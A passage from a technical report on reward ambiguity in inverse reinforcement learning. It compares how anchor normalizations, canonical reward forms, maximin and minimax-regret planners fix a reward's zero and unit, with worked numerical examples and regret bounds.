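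Lazzati and Metelli also proved that the hypercube favours some policies over others. In their example, an environment with two states and four deterministic policies, one policy is optimal for only a sixth of the rewards in the hypercube, instead of a quarter, as the discount approaches 1. Another drawback is that the worst-case problem is generally hard to compute, because finding the worst reward means maximizing a convex function.

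### Averaging over the feasible set

They propose minimizing average regret instead. They replace the hypercube with limits on value functions and advantages, chosen so that every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal volume of rewards. Minimizing average regret amounts to planning with the average reward, which they call the centroid, as maximizing expected reward does in inverse reward design.

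The centroid has a simple formula. V is positive as often as negative, so it averages to zero and only the average of A remains. After rescaling, the results are:

| Assumed expert | Centroid reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Optimal and deterministic | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for any other |
| Maximum-causal-entropy | log π(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log π(a\|s), minus the log probability of the expert's most likely action |

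The first row applies to states the expert visits, and the other two assume the expert can reach every state. A planner can estimate all three from demonstrations alone, without a model of the environment. If the assumption about the expert is correct, any policy that is optimal for the centroid in the expert's environment is also optimal for the true reward there.

In a new environment, the centroid rewards the planner for repeating the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a ten-by-ten grid, with the direction of every movement action reversed in the new environment. Their planner mostly repeated the expert's actions, even though they now moved it the opposite way. Repeating them makes sense if the expert valued the actions themselves, but not if the expert was using them to reach a particular square.

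The courier's planner has the same problem. Suppose the footpath always earns 5, the road earns 3 and climbing out of the ditch earns −4. The footpath is better by 0.2 in dry weather, and the road is better by 0.52 in the rain. The centroid gives 1 for the footpath and 0 for the road, so the planner takes the footpath in any weather. Averaging avoids the infinite regret by treating V as zero, but that is also an assumption about the reward.

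### Anchor actions

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, such as when a company replaces its equipment, make an assumption of this kind explicit. They fix the reward of some reference behaviour in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) writes the condition in a general form:

Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s) for every state s.

Here μ is an anchor policy and g(s) is the average reward that it must receive in state s. Common choices include:

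| Normalization | Anchor policy μ | g(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward for one fixed action, as in Rust's 1987 model of engine replacement | Always takes that action | 0 |
| Zero reward for the status quo | Takes the status-quo action, which may differ between states | 0 |
| Rewards in each state sum to zero | Takes all actions with equal probability | 0 |
| Rewards measured from standard medical care | Standard care | Average outcome recorded in state s |

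When g is zero, the anchor policy is worth zero from every state. To see this, write its value function as

V^μ(s) = Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s, a) + γE_μ[V^μ(s')].

If the first term is zero in every state, then V^μ = γE_μ[V^μ], and for γ below 1 the only bounded solution is V^μ = 0. Conversely, if V^μ = 0, the first term is zero. STARC's value-based form meets the same condition, with its fixed policy π as the anchor. The derivation holds for any transition probabilities, so a policy anchored at zero still has value zero when they change.

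To find the anchored reward, *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* starts from r(s, a) = log π(a|s), which exactly explains the behaviour of a maximum-causal-entropy expert whose noise level is 1. Every other reward that explains this behaviour is a shaped version of this one, and the anchor condition determines the shaping potential. The algorithm estimates π by classification, then estimates the action values Q of the anchor policy μ under the reward log π − g. The anchored reward is Q minus its average under μ, plus g. If the anchor changes, only Q has to be estimated again, because π doesn't depend on the anchor.

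The paper also proves that the choice of anchor doesn't affect differences between policy values as long as the transition probabilities and the discount stay the same, but the choice matters when they change. Suppose an observer knows that the footpath leads by 0.2 in dry weather and anchors the rewards for taking the road, climbing out of the ditch and staying at home at zero. The footpath's reward must then be 0.2, and the observer wrongly concludes that it also leads by 0.2 in the rain. If the observer instead anchors climbing out at its true reward of −4, the road correctly leads by 0.52 in the rain. An anchor removes the infinite regret, but the planner can still choose badly if the anchored reward is wrong.

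### Carrying an anchored reward to a new environment

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) start from a chosen anchor and study how estimation errors spread. They observe an expert in a source environment and plan in a target environment that may differ in its transition probabilities, discount or penalty for departing from a reference policy.

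Their minimax method searches for value functions that satisfy the Bellman equations, which relate each value to the reward and the values that follow. The maximization is over test functions that expose violations of those equations. The method doesn't consider a worst case over rewards, because the anchor already fixes a single reward.

The obvious approach is to estimate the source reward first and then plan with it. Any failure to solve the source equation then distorts the target reward. Hao and colleagues instead solve the source and target equations together, and prove that this removes the distortion to first order. The cancellation takes three steps:

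1. Suppose the estimated action values in the source are off by Δ. The anchored reward is then off by Δ minus its average under the anchor policy.
2. The same error makes the source equation fail by −(I − γ₁P₁)Δ. Here γ₁ is the source discount, I leaves a function unchanged, and P₁ averages it over the next state and the anchor policy's next action.
3. Applying the inverse of I − γ₁P₁ to this failure gives −Δ. The joint solution in effect adds this correction, minus its anchor average, to the target equation, which cancels the error in the reward.

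Errors in estimating the transition probabilities remain. With unlimited data, both approaches give the same answer. Hao and colleagues also bound the regret for finite data, assuming, among other things, that the data cover the relevant states and actions well. For both approaches, the bound shrinks in proportion to the inverse fourth root of the sample sizes, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

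They tested the method in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using "no treatment" as the anchor action. With 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and the weakest penalty, solving the equations together reduced the squared error in target state values from 83.4 to 6.7. Regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

A variant that learned a correction to the two-stage solution had similar regret, but its squared error in the source reward was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the two-stage approach and 4.8 for the full method. The error was large because the variant estimated the value of no treatment poorly, and every reward is measured relative to that action. *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also warns that a fixed anchor action needs plenty of data, so it allows an average over several actions instead.

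### The unit ball

*Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) bounds the candidate rewards without an expert. Rewards are again weighted sums of features, and the candidates are all rewards whose weight vectors have an L2 norm of at most 1 (the unit ball). The agent learns several policies in advance and, when told the reward, uses whichever policy is best for it. The aim is to choose the policies to maximize the agent's value under the worst candidate reward.

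Zahavy and colleagues argue that this choice isn't restrictive, because the scale of a reward doesn't affect its optimal policy and the ball contains every direction. That is correct for a planner that solves one reward at a time, but a worst-case objective also depends on how far the set extends in each direction.

An agent that learns only one policy picks the one with the shortest vector ψ of average discounted features, because the worst reward in the ball points opposite to ψ and gives a value of −‖ψ‖. In a made-up example, policy X has features (0.5, 0.5) and policy Y has (0.8, 0.1). Their lengths are 0.71 and 0.81, so the agent picks X. If we record the first feature in a unit twice as large, the vectors become (0.25, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.1), with lengths 0.56 and 0.41, and the agent picks Y. The choice changes even though the ball still contains every direction and each reward still has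 the same optimal policy, so the scale-invariance argument doesn't carry over.

Zahavy and colleagues point out that if the reward set is a hypercube, with each weight anywhere between −1 and 1, the worst reward gives every feature a weight of −1, whichever policies the agent has learned. If exactly one feature is active at each step, the entries of ψ add up to 1, so every set of policies has a worst case of −1. The hypercube made worst-case regret finite, but it produces another tie when the planner uses values instead of regret.

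With the unit ball and d such features, they proved that no set of policies can have a worst case above −1/√d. If a set reaches this limit, its worst reward assigns −1/√d to every feature. This reward is constant, so all policies are equally good under it. The worst case then comes from the reward's zero point, not from a task the agent handles badly. In a further experiment, the researchers required the weights to average zero, which excludes nonzero constant rewards. More policies then contributed to the result, and they differed more from one another.

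Zahavy and colleagues also describe apprenticeship learning, which subtracts an expert's features ψ_E from the planner's features ψ. The worst case becomes −‖ψ − ψ_E‖, so the planner matches the expert's features as closely as it can. An exact match gives the planner zero value relative to the expert under every reward, regardless of the features' units. If an exact match is impossible, for example because the environment has changed, the units determine which mismatch the planner accepts.

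## Putting the canonical forms into a maximin rule

Most of the cautious planners described so far set their zero point by subtracting the value of some reference behaviour. Canonical forms do this too, although researchers designed them to measure distances. We can therefore work out which reference each form uses and what a maximin planner would choose with it. The derivations and calculations below are original to this report unless a source is named.

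### The reference point inside a canonical form

STARC's value-based form shapes each reward with the value function of a fixed policy π0, so it lowers every policy's value by J(π0):

J'(π) = J(π) − J(π0).

A maximin planner that uses these canonical rewards maximizes its smallest improvement over π0 across the candidate rewards. FREEHAND has the same objective, with a reference distribution in place of π0. Adding a constant to one candidate no longer affects the choice, because the constant changes the value of π0 by the same amount.

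The choice now depends on π0 instead. A designer can still make any efficient policy win, by using it as π0.

Every other STARC canonicalization also subtracts the value of a fixed point. Let c be such a function:

1. c(R) differs from R only by shaping and S'-redistribution, so it lowers the value of every policy by the same number k(R).
2. c is linear, so k is linear too, and k(R) = x · R for some fixed vector x.
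3. If R gives every policy the same value, c(R) is zero everywhere. Then x · R must equal that common value, which is η · R for the occupancy measure η of any policy.
4. The vector x − η is therefore perpendicular to every reward that gives all policies the same value. The vectors with this property are exactly the combinations of differences between occupancy measures.

So x lies in the affine hull of the occupancy measures, which is the set of their weighted averages with weights that add up to 1 but may be negative. Conversely, every point of the affine hull is the zero of some canonicalization, because we can move the zero of any given form by adding a suitable constant reward. So choosing a STARC canonicalization for a maximin planner includes choosing a reference point, which need not correspond to a policy.

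### A zero that no policy can reach

The minimal L2 form projects a reward function onto the directions in which occupancy measures differ, so the value it subtracts is the reward function's value at the point closest to the origin in the affine hull of those measures.

For the courier who can take the road, the footpath or a taxi, this point gives the footpath a "probability" of 3.24, and the road and the taxi −1.12 each. The largest entry in each occupancy measure is the long stay at home. Only the footpath shortens this stay, from 9 discounted steps to 8.55, so moving far in its direction makes the vector shorter. Under the original reward, the road is worth 3, the footpath 4.1 and the taxi 1, while the reference point is worth 8.80, more than twice as much as the best policy.

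Suppose a second candidate values the road at 3 and the other two options at 1. Its reference point is worth −1.24. The table compares the minimal and value-based forms when π0 chooses uniformly among the three options.

| Canonical form | First candidate: road, footpath, taxi | Second candidate: road, footpath, taxi | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-based, uniform π0 | 0.30, 1.40, −1.70 | 1.33, −0.67, −0.67 | 2/3 road, 1/3 footpath |
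| Minimal L2 | −5.80, −4.70, −7.80 | 4.24, 2.24, 2.24 | Footpath |

With the minimal form, the first candidate gives a lower value than the second whatever the courier does, so the second has no effect on the plan. This happens because of how long the courier stays at home after the trip, which has little to do with caution. The minimal form's tighter regret bounds don't justify using its zero point for planning.

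### What the reference policy does off its own path

Like an anchor policy, π0 also has value 0 from every later state. This removes arbitrary potentials from those states, but a planner that recomputes its worst case can still reverse its plan.

In the earlier junction problem, the planner could leave at once and earn 4 under both candidates, or go on and choose among A, B and C. Let π0 leave at once, but choose A if it ever reaches the junction. Measured from the start, going on and taking B improves on π0 by at least 1, so the planner goes on, intending to take B. At the junction, however, the canonical form sets the value of A to zero. B is 4 worse than A under R1, so the planner takes A and ends up 2 below π0 under R2. This happens because the values at the junction are measured against an action that π0 never actually takes. Keeping a running total of canonical rewards prevents this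 error, as it did with arbitrary potentials.

### EPIC's imaginary world

EPIC's canonical form also subtracts the same number from the value of every policy. That number is the value of acting at random in an imaginary world where the next states are random too. Gleave and colleagues deliberately include impossible transitions, so the reward assigned to an impossible transition may determine what a maximin planner does.

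A Maximin planner chooses among A, B and C, which are worth 10, 6 and 0 under R1 and 2, 5 and 4 under R2. Each option leads from a start state to an end state where nothing more is earned. EPIC samples states and actions uniformly, with γ = 0.5. If all other rewards are 0, EPIC subtracts 4 from R1's values and 2.75 from R2's, and the planner takes A 3.6% of the time and B otherwise.

Now suppose that R2 also gives −9 for choosing an option and remaining at the start, a transition that never happens. EPIC then adds 4 to R2's values, so they become 6, 9 and 8, while R1's are 6, 2 and −4. The planner always takes A, the worst option under R2. The two versions of R2 give every policy the same value, so a STARC canonicalization would map both to the same reward, and adding the −9 wouldn't change the planner's choice.

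DARD and SRRD can reverse how a single candidate reward function ranks policies, so they are unsuitable for planning even without the maximin rule.

### The choice among A, B and C

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) calls maximin over a set of rewards the robust-reward control problem. It proves that entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for acting randomly, solves a problem of this kind. Adding the same constant to all candidates, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the maximin solution, so a candidate's zero and unit matter only relative to those of the other candidates.

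For A, B and C this gives a simple formula. Let z1 and z2 be the values subtracted from R1 and R2. Choosing A with probability p and B otherwise is worth 6 + 4p − z1 under R1 and 5 − 3p − z2 under R2. These are equal when

p = (z1 − z2 − 1)/7.

The planner takes B if the result is below 0 and A if it is above 1. It never takes C, because B is better under both candidates.

An appendix by Skalse and colleagues describes a standard form for one-off choices. It sets the utility of one reference option to zero and scales the whole utility function to an L2 norm of 1. If the reference option is C, then z1 = 0 and z2 = 4, and the planner takes B. The planner also takes B when the reference option is B, but takes A when the reference option is A. Scaling to a norm of 1 changes none of these choices.

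The uniform policy seems a more neutral reference. Its values are 5.33 and 3.67, so the planner takes A 9.5% of the time. If we also divide each candidate by its attainable range, which is 10 for R1 and 3 for R2, the planner takes A 27% of the time.

However, the uniform policy depends on how the designer lists the actions. If two buttons lead to A, the uniform policy takes A half of the time, and its values become 6.5 and 3.25. Without division by the range, the planner then takes A 32% of the time, although the available outcomes are the same. If two buttons lead to C instead, the planner always takes B. The minimal L2 form has the same problem, because in a one-off choice the uniform policy is the point closest to the origin.

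| Zero point | Values subtracted from R1 and R2 | Share of A | Share of A after dividing by range |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 and 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Uniform policy | 5.33 and 3.67 | 9.5% | 27% |
| Uniform policy, with A listed twice | 6.5 and 3.25 | 32% | 45% |
| Best policy under each candidate | 10 and 5 | 57% | 29% |

### Minimax regret

The last row of the table uses a different rule, minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest regret across the candidates is smallest. Regret under a candidate is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for that candidate. Here the regret is 4 × (1 − p) under R1 and 3p under R2. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 4/7, where both are 1.71.

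In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) argue for minimax regret over maximin. Under minimax regret, a policy counts as bad under a reward only if another policy would have done better under that reward. A maximin planner may instead focus on a candidate under which every policy does badly and little can be gained. Minimax regret also guarantees that if the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any candidate.

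Shaping doesn't affect minimax regret, because it shifts every policy's value by the same amount. Duplicated actions and rewards on impossible transitions don't affect it either. But no STARC canonicalization can set the best policy's value to zero for every reward, because canonicalizations are linear in the reward and the best policy's value isn't. The best values under R1 and R2 are 10 and 5. Under their sum, A, B and C have values of 12, 11 and 4, so the best value is 12, not 15.

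With a finite list of candidates, minimax regret takes little more computation than maximin. The planner first solves an ordinary planning problem for each candidate to find its optimal value, then subtracts that value from the policy's value under the same candidate in the maximin linear program. Regan and Boutilier handle the harder case in which any reward within given limits is possible. They alternate between finding a policy with low regret under the rewards considered so far and searching for a reward under which that policy's regret is higher. Each search is a mixed-integer program with a variable for every state and action.

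The weakness of minimax regret is that its zero depends on which other options are available. Suppose we add an option D worth −100 under R1 and 6 under R2. The planner never takes D, but D raises the best value under R2 from 5 to 6, so the share of A falls from 57% to 43%. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition from voting theory that adding an option shouldn't change the choice among the others. A zero fixed at C, without division, would satisfy this condition.

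Minimax regret also does not fix the unit of each reward function. Doubling R2 lowers A's share from 57% to 40%. Dividing by the range lowers it to 29%, although the same division raised A's share when the uniform policy was the zero. In both cases, the division enlarges R2 relative to R1. This makes R2 the worst case less often when the planner compares gains over a reference, because gains under R2 are larger, and more often when the planner compares losses, because losses under R2 are larger.

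### Why agreement up to a constant factor isn't enough

Two STARC distances can lead to substantially different maximin choices, even when they use the same canonical form. This can happen although all STARC distances agree up to constant factors.

Another option is to keep the zero at the uniform policy and divide each candidate by a norm. Before the division, the canonical values of A, B and C are 4.67, 0.67 and −5.33 under R1, and −1.67, 1.33 and 0.33 under R2. With the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, R1 is 3.2 to 3.3 times as large as R2, so the share of A is 26% or 27%. But STARC also allows weighted norms. If almost all the weight is on B, R1 is about half as large as R2, and the planner almost always takes B. If almost all the weight is on C, R1 is nearly 16 times as large, and the share of A rises to nearly 40%.

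STARC's theorems allow all of these norms, although changing the norm can change each candidate's unit by a different factor. They don't constrain the zero either, since value-based forms with different policies π0 all qualify. The norm doesn't affect the maximin choice if the reference point is efficient, but otherwise it can.

### Candidates with almost nothing at stake

Dividing by a norm makes all candidates the same size, including those under which the options barely differ. Suppose a third candidate, R3, gives 0.001 to C and 0 to A and B. Without division, adding R3 to the other two candidates has no effect on minimax regret, because no policy can have a regret above 0.001 under R3. After each candidate is divided by its range, a policy that never takes C has the maximum possible regret under R3. The planner now takes A 37.5%, B 15.6% and C 46.9% of the time.

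| | Value under R1 | Value under R2 | Value under R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice without R3 | 7.14 | 4.14 | 0 |
| Choice with R3 | 4.69 | 3.41 | 0.0005 |

In effect, R3 rules out any policy that rarely takes C. This effect would be just as strong if the 0.001 were a billionth. It disappears at exactly zero, because STARC leaves a completely indifferent reward at zero instead of rescaling it. A tiny error in a learned reward can therefore greatly change the planner's behaviour.

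With the zero at the uniform policy, R3 alone can rule out a policy even without division. R3 is positive only for policies that take C more than a third of the time, and no mix has a positive value under all three candidates. The highest worst-case value is therefore 0, and the planner must choose the uniform policy, however small R3's rewards are.

This zero also creates ties when one candidate is completely indifferent. That candidate gives every policy a value of 0, so no policy's worst case can be above 0, and all policies at least as good as the reference under both R1 and R2 tie. B, the uniform policy and any mix of A and B with up to 44% A then count as equally good. The planner can avoid this by dropping indifferent candidates. Minimax regret doesn't need this step, because every policy has zero regret under an indifferent candidate.

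The same special case arises in moral philosophy, where the candidates are ethical theories and the question is how someone unsure which theory is right should act. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* leaves indifferent theories unscaled and observes that their scaling doesn't matter. That is true for the article's own rule, which maximizes an expected value, but not for a rule that maximizes the minimum.

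Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents with one reward function per ethical theory. They normalize each theory by dividing by √(variance + 10⁻⁶), where the constant is mainly there to avoid dividing by zero. It also shrinks theories whose standard deviation is well below 0.001, which softens the jump at zero variance. But the constant makes the result depend on the unit of reward. R3's standard deviation is about 0.0005, so the constant reduces its influence by more than half. If we recorded all rewards in a unit a thousand times smaller, the constant would have almost no effect.

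Another remedy is to measure a candidate's range over many decisions instead of one. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) does this when it tests choice rules learned from comparisons. It divides the largest regret over all possible sets of options by the largest range over all of them. If R3's options differed by 10 in some other decision, its 0.001 here would count as a ten-thousandth of its range, and the planner would go back to 29% A. This doesn't help with a candidate that is nearly indifferent in every decision.

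### Whether scale means anything

The R3 example looks absurd only if its 0.001 is in the same unit as R1's 10. Researchers disagree about whether rewards or utilities from different sources have a common unit.

On one view, the scale carries no information about preferences. A utility function represents an ordering over options and gambles, and multiplying it by a positive number leaves that ordering unchanged. In an example from *Statistical normalization methods*, we can't tell from two people's utility functions alone whether Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's preference for beer over vodka. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that if one theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", adding them up gives the second far too much weight. They propose that each theory's influence should depend only on its probability. On this view, dividing by a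 norm removes an arbitrary choice of units, and R3 deserves the same influence as any other candidate.

On the other view, the scale measures how much is at stake. People often compare how strongly they and others want things, and many moral theories require them to. Ecoffet and Lehman regard it as a flaw if raising the stakes for one theory doesn't increase its influence, and one of their methods, which gives each theory an equal budget for voting on actions, has this flaw. On this view, R3 is a weak preference and should give way to a strong one.

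The source of the candidates can settle part of the dispute. If they all come from one person's noisy comparisons, and the model of the noise is right, the error rates fix a common unit. Regan and Boutilier ask a single user whether particular rewards exceed particular numbers, so their candidates also share a scale. Dividing each candidate by its own range would discard what the user said. If the candidates come from optimal behaviour, or from networks trained with different objectives, the data give no reason to prefer one ratio between their units over another.

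Those who want to equalize the candidates still have to decide what to equalize. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same best and worst values in each decision. The economist Amartya Sen had already objected to a similar rule for comparing people, because other rules are just as symmetrical, such as setting the worst option to 0 and the sum over all options to 1. Andrew Sepielli asked why we should equalize the maximum and minimum rather than, say, the maximum and mean. *Statistical normalization methods* argues that equalizing the variance best captures the idea of giving every theory an equal say.

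Normalizing by variance makes the result depend on duplicated options again. The Alignment Forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* compares five rules and finds that only equalizing the maximum and minimum is unaffected by copies. The effect can be small. If the planner minimizes regret divided by the standard deviation, listing A twice raises its share from 28.8% to 29.7%. The post adds that being unaffected by copies matters less if the options come with their own weights. In a decision problem, those weights could be the probabilities of a reference policy, but then both the unit and the zero depend on that policy.

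An intermediate position gives each theory the same total influence, but more of it in decisions where more is at stake. The philosophy article equalizes the expected variance over all the decisions a person might face. It points out that equalizing within each decision can lead to cycles, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. Ecoffet and Lehman similarly divide by the average variance over the states that the agent visits. A theory then has little influence in a state where its values for the options hardly differ, and more where they differ greatly. The agent's policy determines which states it visits, so the policy also affects the unit.

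### How much caution can guarantee

A worst-case rule may not protect the planner much, even when every candidate has a zero and a unit. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, measures regret as a share of the attainable range, as STARC's guarantees do, and calls it proportional regret. Changing the reward's scale or zero doesn't affect this measure. Dividing regret by the best value alone would remove the effect of scale, but the result would still depend on an arbitrary zero.

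Turner proved that if the candidates include a reward and its reverse, no policy can guarantee a proportional regret below one half. Reversing a reward swaps the best and worst policies, so a policy with proportional regret q under the reward has 1 − q under its reverse, and one of these is at least one half. For example, B has a proportional regret of 40% under R1 and 60% under its reverse. Choosing A half the time and C half the time gives 50% under both, which is the best possible guarantee.

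A planner that uses a canonical form may do worse. Any gain over its reference under R1 is an equal loss under the reverse of R1, so the largest gain it can guarantee is 0. It therefore chooses a policy that is worth as much as the reference under both reward functions. If the reference is A, the planner takes A and loses as much as it possibly could if the reverse of R1 is true.

Turner's condition holds whenever the candidates include every reward function on states with values between two limits, as they do for a planner that knows only the limits. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) used a similar result, which it credits to Everitt and colleagues. It argued that if we know nothing about how a person's behaviour falls short of their goals, observing that behaviour can't rule out a loss of at least half the worst possible regret. Data that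 exclude the reverse of each candidate allow a stronger guarantee. With only R1 and R2, minimizing proportional regret limits the loss to 29%.

The planner can also do better if someone corrects it later. Suppose a supervisor replaces the planner's policy with the right one after t steps, and the planner has stayed where it can be sure of returning to its starting state within k steps. Turner showed that its proportional regret is then at most 1 − γ^(t+k), whatever the true reward is. With γ = 0.99 and t + k = 10, this bound is 9.6%. Turner notes that such perfect correction is unrealistic, and that it comes too late if the planner has to make an irreversible choice at the start.
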